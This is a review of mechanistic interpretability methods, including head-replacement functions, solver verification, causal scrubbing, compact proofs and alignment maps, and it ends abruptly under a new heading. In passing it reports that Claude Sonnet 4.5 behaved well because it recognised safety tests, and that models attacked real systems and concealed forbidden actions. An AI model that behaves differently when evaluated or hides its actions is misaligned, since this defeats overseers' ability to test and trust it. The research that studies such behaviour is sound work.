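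Average overlap was roughly 0.6 to 0.8 in GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, and lower in BERT, whose heads can also attend to later tokens. The best function for a head was usually one that the language model had written for a different head. This happened in 95.8 per cent of cases for GPT-2. Many of GPT-2's heads matched functions that attend mainly to the first token. Researchers call such heads attention sinks, and removing them often makes little difference.

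Hayes and colleagues then inserted the functions into the running models, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by as little as 16 per cent on average. Scores on six question-answering tests did not fall significantly until 30 to 40 per cent of the heads had been replaced.

They compared these results with two controls. In the first, functions from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000 per cent by the time they had replaced 5 to 10 per cent of heads. The second control, deleting the heads, is a fairer comparison because a wrong function feeds misleading information into the network. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the functions kept perplexity lower than deletion did at every level tested, which is evidence that they capture something useful. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the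 heads had been replaced or deleted.

The question-answering results are much weaker evidence. Deleting heads did about as well as replacing them until roughly half were removed in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama, so for these two models the tests mostly show that the heads had little effect on the answers. Hayes and colleagues conclude instead that their replacement functions almost completely capture the role of up to 30 to 40 per cent of heads.

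### Checking a circuit with a solver

Both studies accept approximate matches. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) looks for exact ones using a solver, software that either finds values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that none exist. Somani uses the solver to search for an input on which a circuit and a program disagree. If none exists, the two are equivalent on the declared set of inputs. These proofs cover every decision in the set, whereas Wu and colleagues' proofs for group operations guaranteed a minimum accuracy.

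The main task is to choose a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened a quotation. Somani verifies four properties:

- The circuit makes the same choice as the program.
- Changes that should not matter to the task do not alter the choice.
- Every connection in the circuit is necessary for at least one input.
- Small changes to the final residual stream cannot reverse the choice.

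Somani uses three kinds of verification, and what they prove depends on what the solver examines.

**Direct verification** translates the neural circuit into formulas. Somani did this for a network of about 8,000 parameters, built from components that are easy to express as formulas. All four properties held for a three-connection quotation circuit and a six-connection bracket circuit, on 128 inputs each. Running every input would have established the first property, but the fourth covers infinitely many possible changes, so it needs a proof.

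**Surrogate-mediated verification** is for circuits that are too hard to translate. Somani trains a small network to imitate the circuit and has the solver compare the program with the imitation. One program for quotation marks matched all the examples used to select it, but the solver found a three-symbol input on which it was wrong. A program for counting brackets passed. The proof is about the imitation, so it applies to the original circuit only if the two agree on every input in the set.

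**Constructed verification**, which Somani calls verified distillation, changes the network so that it contains the program. Somani turned to it for a GPT-2-sized model after failing to find a small circuit that was always right. On new prompts, one bracket circuit chose correctly 247 times out of 256, and its successor 255 times out of 256. A quotation circuit with 17 connections scored 511 out of 512. One error is enough to refute a claim of equivalence, though these results would be excellent in most interpretability research. The only bracket circuit with no errors used all 144 attention heads.

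### Retraining around the program

To construct a circuit, Somani replaced the attention patterns of selected heads with short programs that use only token identities and positions. Replacing parts of a network usually does some damage, which retraining can repair. Retraining the small network restored the right answers, but the network learned to bypass the program, so removing the program didn't change the answers. Penalising this made the answers depend on each replaced head, but some of the computation moved to another head. Somani had to replace that head as well, and train the network to depend on the programs both separately and together.

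The same thing seemed to happen in the larger model. After long retraining, it made the right choice on all 1,280 prompts, even when Somani removed both programs. Somani then removed the two original heads from the model as it was before any replacement, and it still made the right choice on 1,256 prompts. The larger model therefore already had another route that handled 98.1 per cent of the prompts, and retraining had only extended it to the other 24.

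Good performance after replacement and retraining is therefore poor evidence that a program performs the same function as the part it replaced. A simple check is to remove the program afterwards and see whether performance drops. Hayes and colleagues did not retrain their models, so the models could not learn to work around mistakes in the functions, but existing backup pathways could still have masked such mistakes.

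Somani solved this by freezing the whole model except for the weights that the program heads use to read and write information. Removing the programs then also removes everything that training changed, so training cannot create a way around the programs. The resulting model was right on all 1,280 prompts, and on 1,256 without the programs, as before.

One of the two programs was unnecessary. The final circuit has three connections: from the token embeddings to the first MLP, from there to the remaining program head, and from the program head to the output. All four properties held on the 1,280 prompts, and the full check took 67 seconds. Removing any connection from the isolated circuit changed the choice on half of the prompts. In the complete model, where the old route still operates, the two programs together are needed for only 24 prompts.

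Somani verified the circuit in a modified network. The model's attention and activation functions already differed from GPT-2's. Somani then removed its layer normalisation, replaced two heads and retrained their remaining weights. Replacing the heads and retraining raised perplexity on ordinary text from 24.7 to 25.6. Somani does not claim that the original heads computed what the program computes, or that the original model contained a three-connection circuit.

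The proof also covers only the choice between two quotation marks on the listed prompts. Somani used all 1,280 prompts to build the circuit and held none out for testing. The solver found a counterexample among very short artificial inputs outside the list.

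## Measuring how much of a model an explanation accounts for

Exact verification works only for small circuits, so most researchers accept an approximate explanation and report how much of the network's performance it recovers. An explanation that recovers 95 per cent of the performance can still be wrong about which strategy the network uses.

Suppose a researcher tests a network on 100 two-hop prompts, of which 90 contain a single chain and ten also contain a distracting one. The network follows the correct chain and gets all 100 right, but the researcher wrongly concludes that it picks an end item at random. That strategy would get all 90 single-chain prompts right and, on average, five of the other ten. The wrong explanation therefore recovers 95 per cent of the network's accuracy, and the only evidence against it comes from the ten prompts with a distracting chain.

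Errors can also cancel when losses are averaged across prompts. Suppose the network's loss is 0.2 on every prompt, while a surrogate built from the explanation has a loss of 0.1 on half the prompts and 0.3 on the rest. Both average 0.2, so the explanation recovers 100 per cent of the performance even though the two losses differ on every prompt.

A high score also does not show that every part of a circuit is needed, since the whole network would score 100 per cent. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested several published circuits. For two of them, removing 20 per cent of the connections made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

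### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced the stricter test that Brinkmann and colleagues later used on their path-finding transformer. The test simultaneously replaces everything the hypothesis implies is irrelevant. The axioms for the 2-SAT network require a way to translate the network's activity into a program's values and back, but causal scrubbing only requires the hypothesis to specify which inputs should be interchangeable for each component.

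Redwood's illustration is a network that reads three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B checks the second number, and component D checks whether A or B found one. The third number and component C don't matter. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test could go like this:

1. D's answer is yes, so pick another input at random for which it is also yes, such as (1, 9, 2).
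2. For this new input, A's answer is no and B's is yes. Pick a separate input for each that gives the same answer, such as (2, 0, 8) for A and (7, 4, 1) for B.
3. Replace whatever A and B supposedly ignore with values from random inputs, and do the same for C.
4. Run the network on this mixture and compare its loss with the normal loss.

If the hypothesis is right, the loss should hardly change.

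Redwood applied the test to a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The hypothesis was that two attention heads checked that the string started with an opening bracket and had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while a third checked that no bracket closed before it had opened. The hypothesis recovered 88 per cent of the model's performance when it included a detailed account of how the first two heads got their information, 84 per cent with a detailed account of the third head instead, and 72 per cent with both. More specific hypotheses permit more swaps, so they have more chances to fail.

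These percentages make the match look closer than it was. Redwood set 100 per cent at the network's normal loss (0.0003) and 0 per cent at its loss when the labels were shuffled. Even if the shuffled loss were only 0.69, the loss from giving both labels equal probability, a score of 88 per cent would mean a loss of about 0.083, more than 250 times the normal loss.

The standard account of induction heads did even worse on this test. In its simple version, a head matches the current token against each earlier token's predecessor. In a two-layer model without MLPs, this version recovered only 35 per cent of performance on text where induction was likely to help. It had identified a real mechanism but left out much of what made it work. Redwood raised the figure to 86 per cent by letting the head compare three consecutive tokens and by including more of the first layer's output, with special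 treatment for three heads that attend to repeats of the current token.

A wrong hypothesis can still score well. If two features always occur together in the data, swapping activations between inputs cannot show which one a component detects. Some networks also combine a rough heuristic with components that suppress it where it fails. On inputs where the heuristic works, those components only reduce performance, so an explanation that leaves them out can overstate the heuristic's contribution and hide other omissions. Redwood proposed letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis where it would change the score most.

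Redwood stopped working on interpretability a few months later, partly because of these results. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that causal scrubbing makes explanations look bad because they are unimpressive. The team also came to doubt that it knew how to interpret the percentages. If an explanation scores 86 per cent, the missing part could be a minor detail or the part that matters for safety.

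### Compact proofs

Causal scrubbing draws its replacements at random, so it can miss rare inputs on which a hypothesis fails. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses explanations to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the proof assumes whatever would hurt the network's performance most. The bound therefore takes every input into account, and errors can't cancel out.

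The networks were trained to read $K$ whole numbers and output the largest. In the main experiments, $K$ was four and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, which gives 16.8 million possible lists. These experiments used 151 one-layer transformers with a single attention head and no MLP, each trained with a different random seed. They were right on 99.92 per cent of lists on average. The approach was also checked on 604 more networks with other values of $K$.

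The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of one in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so on the list 12, 50, 49, 3 the head gives about 77 per cent of its attention to 50 and nearly all the rest to 49. Lists such as 50, 49, 49, 49 are much harder, because 50 gets only about 53 per cent.

Running the network on every list proves its exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of proving a bound on accuracy, most of which used the explanation to reduce the computation. One proof relies on the network having only one attention layer, which means that if the network is right on certain simplified versions of a list, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original list. Shorter proofs use the finding that attention depends mainly on the size of the number attended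 to, and check one worst case for all sufficiently small numbers.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check simplified lists | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group small numbers into worst cases | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Group small numbers, without separating averages | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows show how understanding the network can improve the guarantee. Some quantities in the calculation vary a lot with one number in the list and very little with another. Separating the average effect from the small remainder doubled the guarantee with roughly the same amount of computation, but a researcher has to know which quantities behave this way to do it. Guarantees also tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better, even when the proofs were the same length. *Evaluating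 Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of explanations found by other methods.

A guarantee of 70 per cent means that the proof can't rule out mistakes on the other 30 per cent of lists, though the network gets almost all of those right. The figure isn't the share of the network that the explanation covers.

Much of the gap comes from small errors that nobody can explain. The main pattern in the table of attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so replacing the table with that pattern does little harm. But the table is a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee useless. If 100 independent errors are each +1 or −1, their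 sum is typically about 10 in size, but the worst-case bound is 100.

Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors fail to build up. This would be a serious obstacle in deep networks, where errors pass through many layers. Even in the one-layer case, they could not greatly shorten the part of the proof about copying, and the proofs gave them no fundamentally new insight into the networks.

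### An explanation as an estimate

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, uses a standard that does not require worst-case assumptions. According to *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026), an explanation of a trained network amounts to a "mechanistic estimate" of its loss, or in these examples its accuracy. Researchers deduce the estimate from the network's structure, without extrapolating from its results on sample inputs. The estimate is not a guarantee, because it can be too high or too low.

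One way to judge an explanation is to use it to estimate a network's accuracy, then compare the error with that from running the network on random inputs. For a network that is right 95.3 per cent of the time, 10,000 random inputs typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A good explanation should give an estimate at least as accurate with the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that a deductive method can meet this standard if it can use appropriate hints about the network.

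The other way is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how surprising the network's performance remains after an explanation. Suppose a network answers 20 yes-or-no questions correctly. With no explanation, each correct answer is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit, so the total is 20 bits. If all 20 answers follow from three coincidences in the weights, each with a one-in-two chance, the total falls to three bits, one for each coincidence.

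ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. That number can't exceed the information in the weights. A long list of special cases may predict accuracy perfectly and still fail this standard, because each case adds to the total surprise.

AlgZoo is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. It includes transformers, but Hilton's three case studies examine recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update their hidden neurons. These networks were trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

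| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About one error in 13,000 | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial, despite substantial effort |

For the 10-parameter network, the researchers divided the possible inputs into regions where the output follows a simple linear formula, then checked each region. A handful of calculations gave the network's accuracy to within one part in 13,000. Random sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to reach that precision. The total surprise was about 40 bits, which plausibly matches the optimisation used in training. This approach doesn't extend far, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, the researchers had to use approximate symmetries to keep the calculation short.

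In the 432-parameter network, the researchers identified what several neurons compute. One approximately tracks the largest number so far, ignoring the third most recent, minus the latest number. Maximums that leave out one number are useful for this task. In the list 3, 9, 7, leaving out the 9 gives a maximum of 7, which is the second-largest number, while leaving out either of the others gives 9. The researchers also built a network by hand that computes all ten such maximums and scores 99 per cent, but it needs 22 hidden neurons and the trained network has only 16. They could not turn their findings into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

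Many interpretability papers would present findings like these as an explanation. Hilton argues that researchers who hope to understand language models fully should first be able to understand networks of a few hundred parameters easily. The case studies make it hard to believe that anyone is close to fully understanding a large transformer, though they don't show that a transformer as small as the networks studied would be equally difficult.

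### Weights that do nothing useful

Reading weights directly is harder in a language model because of superposition. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the network has features to represent, so features share directions. This creates connections between unrelated features.

Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic studied these connections in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They multiplied its matrices together to get a "virtual weight" for each direct connection between tokens, positions, MLP features and output scores. This expanded the network to about 331 million weights.

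A virtual weight counts as interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to an output token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Someone who read the weights in order of size would mistake this one for something the model had learned. It does little damage because other parts of the network strongly favour different tokens.

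Turner and colleagues measured how much each weight changes the model's predictions and whether removing it raises the loss. Removing the 70 per cent of weights with the least effect on predictions increased the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85 per cent increased it by 0.07. The remaining 15 per cent are still about 50 million weights, many times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, almost half the weights were slightly helpful on average.

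So discarding interference is not enough to make even this small model readable. Turner and colleagues think a different choice of features might give a simpler description, since some of the features they used respond to several unrelated things. Large weights aren't always misleading, though. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights favoured the tokens one would expect.

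### How much understanding to aim for

Results like these have led some researchers to give up full understanding as a near-term goal. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why its team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team was disappointed with progress on superposition and on learned replacements, whose errors showed no sign of disappearing. The paper also cites the problem of backup components. The team now favours problems with a measurable practical result and recommends trying simple methods first.

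Its main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in existing safety tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic researchers found a direction in its internal activity associated with being tested and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The researchers got the direction from a single pair of prompts and understood very little of the rest of the model.

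Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change in December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly pursued a long-term programme to understand networks fully, but now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may reveal less. Another is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. The team still studies model cognition at other levels of description.

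Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the original goal of full understanding. Gao compares it to using a debugger, which can quickly expose assumptions that a programmer didn't know they were making. Full understanding should be most useful when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model may be scheming. Gao also argues that if researchers know why a safety method works, it is more likely to keep working on future models, and they could at least see when it was about to fail.

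*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that the goal is approachable. Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights had to be zero, then removed the parts a given task did not need. According to Gao, a 2022 circuit for one simple behaviour contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left the MLPs unexplained. The sparse networks handled behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

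This is a large improvement, but it does not show how an ordinary transformer works, because the networks are new ones built to be readable. The circuits also passed a weaker test than full causal scrubbing. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori in which such circuits were small and readable but could still misrepresent the model's computation.

A reader replying to Gao argues that no human can fully understand a model. To be certain of any answer about it, a person would have to take in all its detail to rule out hidden structure that could make the answer wrong. The reader still supports most of the research because it may produce useful tools and carry over to future systems.

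Google DeepMind's team would judge the ambitious work by its practical results, while Gao would use stricter tests of explanations. Gao notes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests. Gao's approach is better for finding out which strategy a network uses. The intervention on Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in practice, but it would have worked equally well under many different accounts of how the model reasons.

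## Whether the evidence singles out one algorithm

More than one algorithm may pass the same strict test. The "clock" and "pizza" algorithms both perform modular addition, and several classical methods fit the outputs of transformers that perform linear regression. Part of the difficulty is that "the network implements this algorithm" can mean that the network gives the same outputs as the algorithm, that it also represents the algorithm's intermediate values, or that those values also have the same causes and effects in both.

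### One function, three algorithms

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. It presents two pairs of objects and asks whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If each object is a 0 or a 1, the answer for 0 0 1 1 is yes and the answer for 0 0 0 1 is no. At least three algorithms are right on all 16 possible inputs:

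- **Pairs:** check whether the first two objects match and whether the last two match, and answer yes if the checks agree.
- **Crossed pairs:** compare the first object with the third and the second with the fourth, and answer yes if the checks agree.
- **Counting:** make the same checks as the pairs algorithm but ignore them, and answer yes if the number of 1s is even.

On the input 0 0 1 1, they behave as follows:

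| Algorithm | Results of the two checks | Answer | Answer after reversing the first check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Yes, yes | Yes | No |
| Crossed pairs | No, no | Yes | No |
| Counting | Yes, yes | Yes | Yes |

The three algorithms always produce identical outputs. The crossed-pairs algorithm has different intermediate values, so a probe of those values could tell it from the other two. The pairs and counting algorithms hold the same intermediate values, but only the pairs algorithm uses them, so only an intervention can tell these two apart.

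It isn't always clear which values a system holds. Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit for the task that stores whether the first pair matches and works out the final answer directly from all four objects. It has no gate for the second pair, but one can deduce whether that pair matches, because it does exactly when the first check and the answer agree. To change the deduced value on its own, a researcher would have to change a gate's rule, not just its number. Whether this circuit implements the pairs algorithm depends on how much translation one permits between the circuit's values and the algorithm's, and Geiger and colleagues build that choice into their definition of implementation.

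### Counting the explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to be searched almost exhaustively for explanations. The networks were MLPs, not transformers. The first had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

The researchers first searched for circuits by running every possible subnetwork on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Each circuit had on average about 536 readings consistent with its activity, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

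They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They found 159 placements that passed every patching test, including some for each algorithm.

A neuron can have several readings because its activity is not simply on or off. Suppose its activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if "on" means any activity above 0.5, but an AND gate if "on" means any activity above 1.5. Some of the 45,000 explanations may therefore reflect the crudeness of describing neurons as gates more than real uncertainty about the network. The criteria also don't require a circuit to be minimal, so one circuit can contain another. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they passed causal tests.

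Larger networks had more competing explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but using more than four gates did not clearly reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

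Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique. If its purpose is to predict or control a network, several may serve equally well. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. For readers who want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving any component out. Uniqueness matters most when the algorithms that fit the evidence would behave differently on inputs that someone cares about.

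Language models are too large to search exhaustively, but researchers can search parts of them this way. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and obtained different circuits, which were not functionally interchangeable.

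### When the map does the work

Trained networks rarely keep a variable in a single neuron. Researchers therefore look for a reversible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, that rearranges a layer's activity so that the variable occupies a few coordinates. They apply the map to the activity from two inputs, copy those coordinates from one to the other, reverse the map and let the network finish:

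$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{base}}),\, \phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big).$$

The usual score is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the one the algorithm would give after the same change. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a map with a high score. Its original version allowed only maps that rotate the activity.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, a perfect score is possible for any algorithm that solves the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

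- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every input produces different activity in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result holds because every input produces different activity, so the activity identifies the input. The map can then put any fact about the input into the chosen coordinates, even one the network never calculates. A swap usually creates a combination that no real input produces, so the map can send it back to whatever activity gives the answer the algorithm requires. If nothing is swapped, the map returns the original activity, which is why the network has to solve the task itself.

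Such a map contains the algorithm, and the network only has to turn the result into an answer. The theorem doesn't show that researchers could find the map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments on Pythia language models. They used prompts such as "Ana and Ben went out. Ben gave the keys to", where the answer is Ana. The algorithm first determines the order of the names. With flexible maps, swaps scored 100 per cent even in untrained models, which can't do the task. In the largest model, which began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start of training. Linear maps' scores followed the model's own ability much more closely.

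Flexible maps also removed evidence about which layer holds a variable. In a small MLP trained on the pairs task, linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in the first two, but flexible maps worked well in all three. One algorithm, which starts by copying the first object, scored only about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their maps, so the claim that flexible maps can fit any algorithm holds in principle, but a given search may not find a map that works.

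The natural reply is to restrict the map and test it on new inputs. The map scored poorly when the test prompts contained names absent from its training data. If it had found a variable the model uses, it should have worked for new names too. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, they know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

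Some evidence supports the linear restriction. A rotation was enough to find the pairs algorithm in a trained network. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that required a nonlinear map, although small recurrent networks can store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way.

But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can mislead as well. This requires one direction in the network's activity that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output, which the map can connect even if the network never does. In Pythia-1B, the paper found a map that made the gender of a singular subject control whether the verb was plural. English has no such rule, so a competent model would not need one.

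A second case involved a more plausible variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Given 27 + 64, Llama-3.1-8B answers 91. Replacing the carry with the one from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer to 81. The researchers found a linear map that produced such changes, but removing the two dimensions it relied on lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing two random dimensions left accuracy at 99.1 per cent. The two dimensions could still have had a real role if backup components compensated for their removal. But a similar map could also make swapping the carry change the answer by amounts other than 10, which suggests that the maps were creating the connection between the carry and the answer.

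### Bracket networks and misleading simplifications

Researchers had already found that simple interpretations of attention could mislead. In a balanced string with several types of bracket, each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opening bracket. After "( [ ]", for example, the only valid closing bracket is ")". An obvious way to choose the closing bracket is to attend to the opening bracket it must match, and researchers had seen attention patterns of this kind in trained transformers.

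Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that a transformer doesn't need this pattern. They studied two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only each bracket's type and depth. To be right at every length, the second layer has to make each completed pair of brackets cancel out, because completed pairs don't affect what can come next. If $s(q, x)$ is the attention score that position $q$ gives to bracket $x$, then the difference

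$$s(q, \text{opening}) - s(q, \text{closing})$$

for a matching pair must be the same at every closing bracket $q$ from which the network makes a prediction. The ratio of the attention on the two brackets is then fixed, so the network can scale their value vectors to cancel exactly.

Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including one that attends equally to everything. With equal attention, the square brackets in "( [ ]" cancel and the round bracket remains, so an MLP can predict the correct closing bracket. The attention pattern itself shows no trace of the brackets' structure.

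Standard training also produced varied attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained transformers from 40 random seeds and measured the squared difference between their attention patterns on the same string. Without the restriction on the first layer, the difference averaged 2.20 for networks with position information and 2.27 for those without it, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns. With one version of the restricted first layer, the average fell to 0.24.

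All these networks were at least 97 per cent accurate on strings of familiar length, but those given standard training generalised far from perfectly to strings about 16 times as long. Some of the variation between networks may therefore have arisen because they learned different imperfect solutions. Penalising networks when completed pairs failed to cancel made them more accurate on long strings, so cancellation is a better guide to whether a network has learned the general rule than how its attention patterns look.

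*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* followed with a related test on two-layer transformers trained on strings with 20 types of bracket. The researchers simplified the queries and keys in the second layer. When the arrangement of opening and closing brackets was familiar, four dimensions were enough for the simplified version to make almost the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. The simplification seemed to preserve coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lose finer ones that the network needed for unfamiliar strings.

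A different simplification instead overestimated how well the network would generalise. The researchers replaced each attention pattern with one that gave all its weight to the highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original well on new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting, where the original was about 75 per cent accurate.

Similar failures appeared in models trained to complete Java code. Simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement with the original model on repeated words to 75 per cent in Java and as low as 61 per cent in other programming languages. More deeply nested Java showed no clear gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. The researchers simplified one component at a time in small models, so they did not measure how errors from several simplifications would combine.

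Huang and colleagues later tested their decompiled programs on inputs longer than the training inputs, which can expose such failures. Their programs for the bracket task used nearly the same even attention that Wen and colleagues had described.

### What independently trained networks share

If networks can differ so much inside, researchers could look for what they share. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for an "algorithmic core", a small subspace of a layer's activity that performs the computation for a task and recurs in separately trained networks.

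The method collects two tables. $H$ contains the layer's activity on many inputs, with the average subtracted, and $J$ contains the effect that a small change in that activity would have on the outputs of interest. A singular value decomposition of the product,

$$HJ^\top = U\Sigma V^\top,$$

identifies directions that both vary between inputs and affect the output. Schiffman then tests the strongest ones by ablation. They are sufficient if the network still works when only they remain, and necessary if removing them reduces performance to about chance.

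The first test used three one-layer transformers trained from different seeds on a Markov chain with four states. Their weights were almost unrelated, but each had a three-dimensional core that was necessary and sufficient. The cores were nearly perpendicular in activity space, yet a linear change of coordinates aligned them with correlations of about 0.99. Schiffman fitted a linear rule for how a core changes from one position to the next. The rule's eigenvalues closely matched those of the real chain, which describe how the chain's state probabilities settle over time.

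The task alone would produce much of this seemingly strong evidence of a shared algorithm. The right prediction depends only on the current state, so a network's useful activity amounts to four points, one for each state. Four points centred on their average span at most three dimensions, and a linear change of coordinates can turn almost any such set into any other. The sequence also determines the eigenvalues, since a linear rule fitted from one position to the next would recover them even if each state were assigned a random vector. The cores confirm that the networks use a representation of the current state, but they provide little evidence about how the networks compute their predictions.

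The second test used addition modulo 53. When the networks began to generalise, the fitted rule for "add 1" became a set of rotations, whose frequencies differed between seeds. Schiffman did not have to specify waves in advance. The clock and pizza algorithms both produce rotations for the sum, so this result doesn't show which one a network uses.

The size of the core also depended on when Schiffman measured it. With continued weight decay, it grew from about 15 dimensions to 50 because the network spread the same computation over more frequencies. Weight decay penalises squared weights, so one frequency with a strength of 1 adds a penalty of 1, while ten equally useful frequencies, each with a strength of 0.1, add a total of 0.1. When Schiffman turned weight decay off after the networks had generalised, the cores stayed compact.

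Schiffman found similar cores in six language models from four families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In each, a single direction controlled whether the model gave singular or plural verbs higher probability. When one model was given the prompt "The key next to the cabinets", reversing that direction lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Positions along the direction correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. This is good evidence that the models share a variable that controls the verb, but weaker evidence that they share an algorithm, because the direction appears late in the network and the models could identify the subject in different ways before that.

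On prompts where the model must name the person receiving something, a core at the last token was sufficient but not necessary, because removing it left the behaviour largely intact. Schiffman had to remove cores at both the repeated name and the last token to bring performance close to chance. Finding a core also requires a prior hypothesis about the behaviour. Schiffman accepts that necessity, sufficiency and control do not fully describe a mechanism.

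### Narrowing the field

The pairs task shows how the ways of eliminating rival explanations suggested by these cases could work together. Before fitting anything, a researcher could predict which layer holds the two checks and decide to allow only rotations. The researcher should then run the same search for an absurd algorithm in the trained network and for the pairs algorithm in an untrained one. If either scores as well as the original hypothesis, the original score is almost no evidence that the trained network uses the pairs algorithm.

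The map also needs to be tested on objects that were not used to fit it. If it works only for the objects it was fitted on, it may have memorised them. The network should still solve the task for the new objects, since otherwise a failure could come from the network rather than the map.

Another useful test is to change both checks at once. On 0 0 1 1, reversing either check alone should change the answer from yes to no, but reversing both should give yes. A misleading map that pushed the output towards no whenever a check changed would pass both single tests but fail the joint one.

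Repeating the analysis on several seeds also helps, but agreement between them is most informative about features that a network could lack and still solve the task. For example, all networks that solve the pairs task give the same answers, but they don't all have to compare the first object with the second.

If two algorithms still fit all the evidence, the researcher can look for an input or an intervention for which they predict different results. If there is none, choosing between them changes the description of the network but not any prediction about it.

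## Testing a toy model's strategy in a large language model

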